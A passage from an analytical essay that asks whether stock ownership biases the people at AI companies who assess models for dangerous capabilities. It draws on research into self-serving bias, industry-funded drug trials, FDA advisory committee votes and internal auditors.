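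How much losing $207,500 would matter to her also depends on her other wealth. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). A researcher who has already sold enough equity to retire on may hardly notice the loss, but a colleague who joined last year and plans to buy a house with her first sale probably would.

### Shares pledged to charity

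Many Anthropic employees intend to give much of this money away. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that about half the staff take part in the company's equity donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges to charity, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that matching shares would add about $53 billion, at $95 a share. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

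A pledge makes an employee's own wealth depend less on the share price. If the assessor with 50,000 shares pledges half of them, she loses $103,750 from a 5% fall instead of $207,500. But if she qualifies for the three-for-one match, her charities are due to receive 100,000 shares, worth $8.3 million, and the same fall costs them $415,000. She and her charities together lose $518,750, two and a half times her loss without the pledge. With a one-for-one match and a pledge of 12,500 shares, the combined loss is $259,375, still more than without the pledge.

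Pledging shares to charity can lessen or worsen a researcher's conflict of interest, depending on how much she cares about the charities. The pledge gives her less reason to want a high share price if she made it mainly for the tax relief, but it may give her more if she hopes to pay for malaria treatment. In that case the conflict may also bother her less, because she isn't thinking about herself.

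A good reply to this is that many of the donors want to reduce the danger from AI, and it would be absurd to release a dangerous model to raise money for AI safety. A donor who knew that a model was dangerous would surely see that. The absurdity is less obvious in a case like the twenty hardened systems, where she could honestly report 10% or 35%. Reporting the lower figure then seems to do no harm, and it protects a large donation.

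Giving up her shares altogether might not remove this interest. Judging by TechCrunch's interviews, much of the money would go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. If her colleagues plan to fund the causes she would have chosen, those causes lose billions of dollars when the share price falls, whether or not she owns any stock. Her own pledge adds very little to that total. But she would no longer stand to gain personally, which outsiders could check much more easily than her motives.

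The founders' pledges are less binding. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. All seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, carried by KSL. Even if they keep their pledges in full, they will have about $28 billion left, an average of $4 billion each. A 5% fall in the share price would then cost each founder an average of $200 million.

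Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half. The first threshold is about $124.50 a share, only 3% above the price on 3 December, and 2% of the company would then be worth roughly $45 billion. The board doesn't have to make the transfer, but an employee who cares about the fund's work has some reason to hope that nothing keeps the price just below that threshold.

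## How does money change an honest person's judgement?

Even an honest assessor may misjudge a test result if she owns $4.15 million of her employer's stock. Psychologists use the term "self-serving bias" for the tendency to read ambiguous evidence in one's own favour without noticing. The best evidence for it comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign which answer each participant will want.

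### The motorcycle case

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both knew that they had the same pages and that a judge had ruled after reading them. Before bargaining over a settlement, each guessed how much the judge had awarded.

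The players bargained for small amounts of real money, as Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to them, and they paid "legal fees" for each five minutes they failed to agree. They earned another $1 if they guessed within $5,000 of the judge's award, which was $30,560, so they had a reason to guess accurately. Even so, across a series of experiments with this case, the motorcyclists' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the drivers', according to Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) in *Creating Convergence*.

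The 1995 experiment also varied when people learned which side they were on. Some knew before they read the testimony, while others learned only after they had read it and made their guesses, just before bargaining. Learning late necessarily shrank the gap between the guesses, because people had no side to favour when they made them. The late learners also settled more often, although they had just as much to gain from a good deal as everyone else. Wanting the money seems to do more harm when people already want it as they read the evidence. An AI company's assessor is in the worse of these two positions, because she knows about her shares before she reads the logs.

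This result has held up only partly. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and again saw fewer settlements among people who knew their side from the start. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit rival hypotheses, mostly favoured no effect. They still called the replication successful, which seems generous. The point at which people learn their side probably makes only a small difference.

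The evidence for a gap between the two sides is firmer. In their 1997 experiment, Babcock and colleagues gave the same lawsuit to 49 pairs of business students. Among the 26 pairs who bargained in the ordinary way, the motorcyclist's guess averaged $21,783 more than the driver's, a difference of more than two thirds of the judge's award. Other researchers have found similar effects with different cases. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes a study by Simon and colleagues in which participants believed that the judge had already decided and that they would help to draft the opinion. They had nothing to gain by arguing, but their own verdicts still leaned towards the side the researchers had assigned them.

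People in these experiments also seem to mean what they say, because they lose money by sticking to it. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had people bargain under the threat of a strike that cost both sides money. Pairs with more biased ideas of a fair deal had longer strikes. Someone only pretending to believe in her position would have had good reason to settle sooner.

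### Valuing a company

An assessor, unlike a lawyer or litigant, is supposed to be impartial. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment closer to an assessor's situation. It tested 139 professional auditors, who check whether companies' accounts follow the rules, though nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had.

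The auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. Whether accounts follow the rules shouldn't depend on who the auditor works for. The difference appeared even though there was no real client and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The auditors working for the company also valued the disputed items more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant. Years of experience made no difference to either result.

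The second experiment used money. The researchers put 112 people into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and gave everyone the same information about a company called E-Settle. The agents first advised their clients on the price. Then each agent wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if their figure came within $3 million of the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

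The professors valued E-Settle at $14 million. The sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a $7.8 million gap that was larger than the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the valuations on either side. Paying the agents for accuracy therefore didn't make them impartial. They could also bet on their own figures, doubling the reward if they came within $1.5 million, but those with accurate figures were no more likely to bet than those with inaccurate ones.

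The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and others hoped for up to $10 of future business from the client. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private valuations, which is awkward for critics of equity. Agents who gained nothing from their client's success were still biased in the client's favour. Moore and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to keep money from affecting their judgement because it is such an obvious motive. On this account, they can think "I said that because they paid me" without changing their real opinion.

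Money may still affect belief, because the experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect. Only 56 of the participants were agents, about nine for each combination of side and pay scheme, and their valuations varied by millions of dollars. The experiment also compared agents who had only a side with agents who had a side and a few dollars at stake. It didn't test people who had money at stake but no side, whose position would be closer to that of an assessor who owns shares but has orders to be neutral.

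An older experiment by Messick and Sentis, which Babcock and colleagues describe, isolates the effect of personal gain better because participants had no client or opponent. They imagined that they and another person had done the same job, one for seven hours and the other for ten, and that the seven-hour worker had received $25. They thought fair pay for the ten hours was $35.24 if they had worked them themselves, but only $30.29 if the other person had. However, they were judging what was fair, and personal gain may have less effect on how people judge a question of fact, such as whether a model can break into a network.

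### How the bias works

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes how professionals come to slant their conclusions without deciding to. People who want a particular conclusion look mainly at evidence that supports it. When they can't ignore evidence against it, they examine that evidence more critically than the rest.

Selective checking can produce a wrong answer even if every correction is right. Suppose an assessor has 20 test runs, and the testing software has recorded two real failures as successes and two real successes as failures. The errors cancel out, so the recorded success rate is right. But the rate looks alarming to her, so she rechecks the successes, finds the two false ones and reclassifies them as failures. She doesn't recheck the failures because they don't worry her, and so she misses the two successes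 among them. The success rate is now ten percentage points too low, although she can defend each correction she made.

The same thing happens when people decide what to count. In a study by Hastorf and Cantril, students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a bad-tempered football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Students at each university counted fewer fouls by their own team than students at the other university did. Assessors also have to apply an unclear definition when they decide whether a restarted run is a success.

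In the motorcycle case, the players rated how important they thought a judge would find 16 arguments, eight for each side. Hippel and Hoeppner found that lopsided ratings statistically accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's side early, which fits the idea that people give more weight to arguments that help them. But in the original design the players rated the arguments after bargaining, so a player who had just failed to reach a deal might have rated the other side's arguments lower out of irritation.

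Small concessions may become precedents. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a client use a practice that is barely within the rules. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules, and objecting would mean explaining why she said nothing before. In the third year she approves a clear violation, and by the fourth she is helping to hide it. They offer this as a hypothesis about how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They had no experiment that followed anyone through all four years.

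An assessor could make a similar series of choices with the twenty hardened systems. For one model, she leaves out the two runs that an engineer restarted. For the next, she also leaves out four successful runs in which an engineer corrected a mistyped address, to be consistent. The problem is hard to spot because consistency is usually good in testing. After a few models, her test may exclude nearly every success that a real attacker, who can also restart a program, would have achieved.

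### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

The bias has more effect when the evidence is ambiguous, since few people can persuade themselves to misread a clear measurement. The experiments support this only indirectly. The researchers deliberately chose five unclear cases for the auditors, so the results don't show how much smaller the difference would have been in clear cases.

Closeness to the person who benefits is another plausible cause, and auditors often work with the same client for years. But when Moore and colleagues ran the E-Settle experiment again with another 112 people, they found no clear effect. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them, and some first chatted with them for a few minutes. Agents who never met their clients leaned towards them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, a difference that chance could explain. A few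 minutes of small talk also creates much less closeness than working in the same office for three years.

The researchers also argue that an auditor's judgement is affected by who would be hurt. An auditor knows the client who will be angry about an unfavourable report, while the investors who might lose money are strangers. Punishment for a lenient report is uncertain and may come years later. An assessor is also close to her colleagues, and the people a dangerous model might harm are even harder to picture than investors. This seems right, but none of the three experiments tested it.

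Telling people about the bias doesn't help much. In earlier work with the motorcycle case, Babcock and colleagues warned players about the bias and found no change in their guesses or in how often they settled. The players expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune. Asking people to write an essay from the other side's point of view also failed, according to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*.

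A more specific instruction worked better. In the 1997 experiment, 23 of the 49 pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. The average gap between their guesses was $4,676, compared with $21,783 for the other pairs, and 4% failed to settle, compared with 35%. The researchers concluded that the bias had disappeared, but with so few pairs, the true gap could plausibly have been as large as about $16,000.

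An assessor could do something similar by writing down the best reasons to think the model has crossed the threshold before she drafts her conclusion. This would take almost no effort. But it might become a form that everyone fills in without thinking, and a one-off experiment with students wouldn't reveal that.

An assessor's judgement also depends on whom she reports to. People who must justify themselves to someone whose wishes they know tend to drift towards those wishes. According to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, they reason more self-critically when they answer to experts they respect whose opinion they can't guess in advance. A manager who has already announced the release date is therefore an especially bad person for her to report to, since she knows which result that manager wants.

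### Would she notice?

An assessor who feels the pull of the money and tries to correct for it may correct too little. The E-Settle agents partly noticed their bias. When asked how far their side had biased their private valuations, on a scale from 0 to 10, they gave an average of 4.6. But when they estimated the effect in dollars, the sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuations by $890,000 and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $130,000. These estimates add up to about $1 million, roughly an eighth of the actual gap between the two sides' valuations, so correcting for them would have left most of the bias in place.

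An Anthropic employee who owns equity has written about arguing inside the company for things that would cost it money, and could not recall ever thinking about the equity while doing so. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) gives a reason to be careful with such reports. It found that people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves as better than average read how a bias could have affected those ratings, and still insisted the ratings were accurate.

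The surveys suggest that the employee's statement is weak evidence of whether they are biased, because biased and unbiased people would say much the same thing. Suppose 95% of unbiased employees and 90% of biased ones would honestly report never thinking about the money. If we had thought this employee equally likely to be biased or unbiased, the report should raise the chance that they are unbiased from 50% to only about 51%. The surveys don't prove that the employee is biased, since they describe what people tend to do and none of them concerned shares.

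The employee's record of arguing for costly measures is better evidence, since colleagues could confirm it. To judge that record properly, they would also need to know when the employee could have argued for such a measure but didn't, and nobody records that.

The employee also believes that friends, status and the atmosphere at work distort judgement far more than equity does, and the bias of the E-Settle agents on a flat fee gives this some support. Equity would then be a smaller part of the problem, but still not harmless, and a company can change how it pays people more easily than it can change these social influences.

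### From a few dollars to a few million

An assessor might lose $207,500 from a 5% fall in the share price, which is about 20,000 times the largest payment an E-Settle agent could hope for from future business. Nobody can ethically assign people at random to own millions of dollars of stock in a company and then ask them whether its product is dangerous, so any conclusion about such sums requires a good deal of guesswork.

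Larger sums should make a researcher want the convenient answer more. They may also make her more careful, and she has weeks to work on the logs, whereas the students had about half an hour with the testimony. Her colleagues will read what she writes, and she may have chosen the job because she worries about dangerous AI. But she also chose her employer. The experimenters assigned the students to sides at random, while people who join an AI company have often already decided that it is more responsible than its competitors.

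Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that experience and serious consequences don't remove the bias. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a study of teachers' unions and school boards negotiating real salaries in Pennsylvania, where they again found self-serving ideas of fairness. But as Autor points out, the study wasn't an experiment, and the negotiators may have given strategic answers.

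The auditors are probably the best guide to an assessor's position, because they were professionals with a duty to be impartial and had no reason to argue for anyone. Their bias was much smaller than that of the E-Settle agents. If assessors had the same bias as the auditors, they would side with the company in about eight more of every hundred close calls. Real money and real colleagues could increase that number, and good procedures could reduce it.

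## What has medicine found about researchers with financial ties?

For decades, drug companies have paid medical researchers far more than the few dollars psychologists could offer the people in their experiments. Those medical researchers have published thousands of clinical trials, which compare treatments by giving them to different patients, usually at random. Other researchers have reviewed the trials to see whether company money made a difference.

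### Trials that companies pay for

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed the evidence on company funding and study results for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research. Their 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, draws on 75 papers that compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the company's product worked. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was 1.17 to 1.37. So if 50 of 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, we would expect about 64 of 100 company-funded studies to favour it. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), though the reviewers rated this evidence as low quality.

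Cochrane's website still carried the 2017 edition in August 2026. A newer study of the most cited trials, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, is consistent with that edition's findings. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials companies funded alone and 80% of those they funded with others.

A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, so a company has good reason to test only drugs it expects to work, and its trials may come out well for that reason. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) tests this explanation by comparing trials of the same drugs with different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

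Across the antidepressants and antipsychotics Oostrom studied, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when it was tested against the same rivals without its maker's involvement. She also counted a drug as sponsored if an author worked for its maker or declared a tie to it, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of funding alone. She did find that companies test better drugs, but that can't explain a difference that remains when the drugs are the same.

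### Favourable results without fraud

A sponsor can influence a study without anyone faking data. The Cochrane reviewers noted in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) that this can happen at many points, from the framing of the question to the "spin" in the conclusions.

A company can first give its drug an advantage by choosing what to test it against. A new painkiller will look better against a sugar pill, or a low dose of an older painkiller, than against a full dose of the best one available. Doctors may not learn what they need to know from such a trial, even if it is flawless. Oostrom found that companies choose weaker drugs for comparison. This advantage is in addition to her 49% figure, which holds the comparison fixed.

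Researchers also decide which outcome to treat as the main one. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective on any one measure, it has about a 40% chance of looking effective on at least one of ten unrelated measures, and the researchers can present that one as the main result. Chan and colleagues compared 274 trial plans submitted to a Danish ethics committee with the reports that followed. According to the James Lind Library, an online history of medical testing, they found that what the trial researchers reported depended systematically on whether the result was statistically significant, though the trial researchers denied holding anything back.

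Researchers have more choice in how they analyze the results. Suppose 100 patients take a drug, and 60 recover, 20 don't and 20 drop out. The recovery rate is 60% if the researchers count the dropouts as failures and 75% if they leave them out. The AI assessor with three crashed test runs faces much the same choice.

Finally, choosing which trials to publish can make a drug look better than it is. Suppose a new drug is exactly as good as an old one, and ten trials compare them. By chance, the new drug wins four trials by 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, draws two, and loses four by the same margins. If its maker publishes only the six trials the new drug didn't lose, they show it ahead by an average of about 1.7 points, even though every report is accurate.

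Selective publication explains most of the effect that Oostrom measured. When she added unpublished trials, the sponsor's advantage shrank. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to refuse trials not registered in advance. Other practices changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decline. She found no sign that sponsors chose favourable doses, patients or trial lengths, though they may have used design features she couldn't observe.

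Ordinary quality checks don't catch this. The Cochrane reviewers found no difference in how company-funded and other studies assigned patients to treatments or followed them up. Company-funded studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results only 0.83 times as often as in other studies (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98).

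### Researchers with personal ties

A company's research funding goes to a hospital or university, whereas an assessor's equity belongs to her. Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, looked at personal ties instead. They took a random sample of drug trials published in 2013, 195 in all, and searched for payments or stock linking the drug's maker to each trial's first and last authors, who usually make the main decisions. Of these 397 principal investigators, 58% had a tie. (The search turned up ties for 34 who had not declared them in the paper, although the journal had given them the chance.)

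The drug succeeded in 103 of the 132 trials whose leaders had a financial tie (78%) and in 33 of the other 63 (52%). After adjustment for who funded the trial, the odds of success were 3.57 times as high where there was a tie, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 7.7. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so multiplying them by 3.57 would turn a success rate of 52% into one of about 80%. Also adjusting for the trial's size, phase and design barely changed the odds ratio (3.37, with an interval of 1.4 to 7.9).

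About 10% of the investigators owned stock, but Ahn and colleagues grouped stock with consulting fees, speaking fees and free travel when they compared outcomes. *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) examined stock separately in 509 trials from three leading medical journals. If any author owned stock in the funding company, the odds of a favourable result were 3.53 times as high (interval 1.59 to 7.86), after adjustment for funding and other ties. Personal fees made no clear difference (odds ratio 0.89, interval 0.48 to 1.64).

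This is fairly direct evidence about equity, and the raw numbers are consistent with it. Of the 148 trials funded only by companies, 74 had an author with stock. The published counts imply that between 73% and 82% of those 74 trials succeeded, compared with between 43% and 53% of the other 74. Company funding can't explain this gap, because companies funded all 148 trials.

However, stock ownership tends to coincide with other factors, such as employment. At least one author worked for the company in 76% of the company-funded trials, and many of the shareholders were probably employees. A company might also assign its own staff to trials of its most promising drugs. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado urge caution about the adjusted figures because the ties overlap, and they cite an earlier study of heart trials that found no link between stock and results. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence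 in Randomized Controlled Trials* likewise found no link between conflicts of interest and results favouring the funder in 178 trials of hand surgery.

Companies may also hire the best researchers, so that a tie is partly a mark of skill. Ahn and colleagues accept that companies look for experts but say this doesn't explain why the experts' trials favour the drug. It could, though, since a good researcher may be better at spotting a drug worth testing. The tie could also be a consequence of the result. Ahn and colleagues looked for ties in the two years before publication, and by then a company might already have known that a trial had gone well and hired the researcher who led it to talk about it.

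Neither study can show that financial ties cause favourable results. Salomeh Keyhani, the senior author of the Ahn study, made the same point to the heart-medicine news site TCTMD, but added that "It would be naive to think financial ties have no impact on an investigator" (Wood, *Conflicting Results*). She is probably right, given the experiments on self-serving bias, but the effect may well be smaller than an odds ratio of 3.57 suggests.

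### Votes on other people's evidence

Some assessors, such as the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, judge other people's test results rather than running tests themselves. Their nearest counterparts in medicine are the outside experts on the advisory committees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States. These experts examine the evidence on a drug and vote on questions about it.

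*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the company behind the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. The reported p-value of 0.03 implies a confidence interval of roughly 1.04 to 2.1. If 60% of members without ties voted yes, about 69% of those with only that tie would have.

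Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with none (an odds ratio of 1.16, with an interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7). This may be because their interests partly cancel out, since a drug's approval may help one company they have ties to and hurt another. Relias Media reported that Pham-Kanter also suggested these members might have more expertise or be more sceptical. But the intervals for the two groups overlap a great deal, so the difference could easily be chance.

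Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) found that members who owned a stake only in the drug's sponsor were also more likely to vote in its favour. Members who sat on an advisory board only for the sponsor had almost five times the odds of supporting it, although the p-value implies that the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 15. Assessors at AI companies usually resemble the members with a single tie, because most of their equity is in one company.

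Two earlier studies had found no significant link between financial ties and votes, and later work hasn't settled the question. In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. They found a much clearer pattern among members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of supporting the drug. But companies may prefer to pay people who already like their products, so this result too may overstate the money's effect.

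### Rosenbaum and her critics

In 2015 the cardiologist Lisa Rosenbaum wrote three essays in the New England Journal of Medicine that questioned medicine's suspicion of industry. In *Reconnecting the Dots* (Rosenbaum, 2015), she granted that some ties may compromise science but argued that others had done a lot of good, and that doctors should assess both rationally instead of reacting with outrage. In the third essay she worried that true experts would lose their places on panels to people "whose key asset is being conflict-free". She later told the Canadian journal CMAJ that nobody wins if doctors refuse to use robust data from a company-sponsored trial.

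Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell, three former senior editors of the New England Journal, replied in *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* (2015) that Rosenbaum was attacking positions nobody held. They thought it didn't help to point out that most researchers are honest, because readers can't tell which ones money has influenced. They accepted research funding and genuine scientific consulting, but thought that doctors who develop a product and hold patents or receive royalties should not evaluate it.

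They also disputed that strict rules drive out expertise. Two of them had run the journal when it barred authors with a financial interest from writing editorials and review articles, and they had nearly always found good authors who had no such interest. They called Rosenbaum's claims about the harm of such rules "data-free".

Four years later, Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, studied a law that effectively kept people with conflicts off FDA drug committees. Members' average expertise fell sharply and, contrary to what the law's supporters might have expected, members voted for approval more often. Cooper and Golec also found only a weak link between ties and favourable votes under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, ties were linked to fewer favourable votes. This study is the best support for Rosenbaum's worry,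 though it covers a single law, and more votes for approval aren't necessarily worse votes.

Both sides could be right about different kinds of work. Vikas Saini, president of the Lown Institute, a health care think tank, told CMAJ that the rules should depend on the stage of research. He said companies and doctors can usefully exchange ideas about a possible drug, but he saw much more danger in a company influencing the design of the trial that determines whether the drug will make the company a fortune. An AI safety researcher may likewise do better work on new safeguards because she is close to the people building the model. But that closeness is a much weaker reason to let her judge whether the model is safe while she holds shares in the company.

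### From drug trials to AI assessments

People who test AI models have at least as much discretion over method as people who test drugs. They choose which dangers to look for, how hard to try to draw them out, what counts as a success, and which results go into the system card. Antidepressant trials mostly use outcomes that psychiatrists have agreed on, whereas AI assessors often have to invent the test. The medical evidence therefore suggests that the assessors' results could favour the company even if every number they publish is correct.

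A drug company usually wants its trial to find an effect, whereas an AI company would rather its tests found no dangerous ability. This makes bias easier for the AI company in one respect, because careless testing makes its model look safer, while careless work in a drug trial tends to hide the drug's benefits. Drug companies' reporting of side effects is a closer comparison, but the medical evidence on it is thin. The Cochrane reviewers could combine only four papers on harms. Company-funded studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so they could be much more likely to do so, or less likely.

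Medicine also has protections that AI mostly lacks. A public register shows that a trial exists, so outsiders can notice if its results never appear or its main outcome changes partway through. OpenAI sets the target scores for its automatic tests in advance, which should make it harder for an assessor to change them to suit the results, but outsiders have no register showing which tests the company ran but did not report.

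Drug companies have to submit trial reports to the FDA before it approves a drug, and researchers have used the FDA's files to find trials that never reached a journal. Oostrom could estimate the effect of selective publication only because she had data on unpublished trials. Nobody outside the AI companies has a similar collection of unpublished assessments, so an equally strong bias in AI safety assessments would be much harder to detect.

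## What happens when a company's own checkers hold its stock?

Many of the researchers in the medical studies worked for hospitals and universities, but an AI assessor works for the company whose product she judges. Her nearest counterpart in an ordinary business is the internal auditor, an employee who checks whether the rest of the company follows the rules and keeps honest accounts. Many internal auditors receive stock in their employer, as do many members of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts and choose its outside auditor. Accounting researchers have studied both groups and have also asked whether stock discourages ordinary employees from reporting fraud.

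### Audit committees and company lawyers

An outside auditor who owns stock in a company she audits violates her profession's independence standards. But many people think audit committee members should own stock in the company, to align their interests with shareholders'. Magilke, Mayhew and Pike (2009), in *Are Independent Audit-Committee Members Objective?*, tested how owning stock affects these members' reporting.

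Magilke and colleagues ran small laboratory markets in which students served as audit committee members. Some students received no stock-like pay. Others received bonuses that rose with the wealth of either the company's current shareholders or its future ones. The students without stock-like pay were the most objective. Those rewarded for current shareholders' wealth preferred aggressive reporting, which makes the company look better, while those rewarded for future shareholders' wealth preferred overly conservative reporting.

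Current and future shareholders both acted in their own financial interest. Suppose a share is worth $100 and a flattering report makes it look worth $110. A current shareholder who sells gains $10, and the future shareholder who buys overpays by $10. If a gloomy report makes the share look worth $90, the buyer gains instead. An assessor who plans to sell in next month's tender offer is like the current shareholder. A new recruit whose employer has promised her $1 million of stock, at a price it will set next month, is more like the future shareholder, because a lower price would get her more shares. But recruits soon become owners, so most assessors would gain from a flattering report most of the time.

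The students had no reputation to protect and no experience of the job, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. *Audit Committee Compensation, Fairness, and the Resolution of Accounting Disagreements* (2012), a similar study led by Jim Bierstaker of Villanova University, tested experienced directors. Fifty-six audit committee members of public companies read about a dispute between a company's managers and its outside auditor. The researchers told some to assume that their pay was all cash, and others that it included either short-term or long-term stock options. According to Accounting Today's *Audit Committee Comp Influences Auditor Support*, members with long-term options were more likely to support the auditor.

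This seems to favour equity, and it may. Someone who can't sell for years has reason to worry that inflated accounts will come to light before she can. But the result also fits the student experiment, where a stake in the future produced too much caution rather than objectivity. For an AI assessor, too much caution might be the better mistake. She would have a financial reason for it only if she expected an accident, and expected it before she could sell. (With fewer than 20 directors for each kind of pay, on average, the size of the effect is also very uncertain.)

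A company's general counsel, its chief lawyer, also has to stop colleagues from breaking rules. *Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality* (Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam, 2015) examined whether high pay weakens that role, treating a general counsel's place among the top executives as a sign of high pay. According to a later paper, *Does the Presence of a General Counsel in Top Management Affect Audit*, the study found lower-quality financial reporting and more tolerance of aggressive accounting at companies where the general counsel was a top executive.

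This is weak evidence about stock, because a lawyer among the top executives has a larger salary, more power and a closer relationship with the chief executive, as well as more equity. Companies that like to test the limits of the rules may also want a senior lawyer. Al Mamun, Balachandran and colleagues (2018), in *Are Corporate General Counsels in Top Management Effective Monitors?*, found that companies with a lawyer in top management had a lower risk of a stock price crash. Such crashes can happen when managers hold back bad news and it then comes out all at once, so this result suggests the opposite.

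### Internal auditors

Stock is a common part of internal auditors' pay. Chen, Chung and colleagues (2017), in *Does Incentive-Based Compensation for Chief Internal Auditors Impact Objectivity?*, surveyed the heads of internal audit at companies on the New York Stock Exchange and got 183 usable responses. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Highlights of internal audit research* (2019), 81% of these companies gave internal auditors incentive pay, and 64% of those used stock or options, which is about half of the 183.

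Chen and colleagues found that outside auditors charged higher fees where internal auditors' pay depended on the company's performance, and that the link was stronger for stock than for cash bonuses. Outside auditors can do less work themselves if they trust the internal auditors, so the higher fees suggest that equity can make a checker's work less useful to outsiders, even if she does it well. This doesn't show that the internal auditors were biased, and companies that pay in stock may differ in other ways that make them costly to audit.

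*Incentives for dishonesty* (Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues, 2017) tested the honesty of internal auditors. The researchers recruited 95 auditors at two conferences in Germany and gave each three minutes to find the ten wrong answers in a list of 30 sums. Auditors scored one point for each error they found and lost half a point for each correct sum they marked as wrong. Each auditor then received the answer key and a stranger's sheet, and reported that person's score. The researchers told the auditors they could report any number and that misreporting had no consequences.

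For 50 of the auditors, these reports determined what people earned. Each of them went through three pay schemes:

| Pay scheme | Average true score | Average reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Each person earns money for her own points | 5.96 | 6.07 |
| Two people compete, and only the winner earns money for points | 5.87 | 4.57 |
| Two people share the money for their combined points | about 6 | 16.4% above the true score |

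The shared scheme most resembles equity, because everyone earns more when one person does well. Each extra point an auditor added to the stranger's score was worth €1 to that auditor, and auditors exaggerated by about one point on average. Of the 50 auditors, 35 reported the true score and 11 reported a perfect 10, which only two people had achieved.

These auditors had the answer key, so most of those who exaggerated knew they were doing it. Seven of the 50 also reported a wrong score when they had nothing to gain, so a few may have been careless. An AI assessor has less opportunity for this kind of lie, since colleagues can read her logs. But she has no answer key, and the misreporting by 15 auditors under the shared scheme is weak evidence of how the 35 honest ones would have scored answers that were hard to read.

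Other studies tried to reflect more of auditors' real work. *The effect of incentive-based compensation on internal auditors' perceptions of objectivity* (Mohd Hanafi @ Omar, 2015) reports an experiment with Australian and Malaysian internal auditors, in which pay that depended on the company's performance threatened objectivity more than pay that depended on the auditor's own performance. *Compensation of internal auditors* (Eulerich, Mazza and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study in which Schneider found that bonuses linked to the stock price could make internal auditors more lenient about breaches of accounting rules. Owning the stock did not have this effect, which is odd, since a fall in the price would hurt an owner too.

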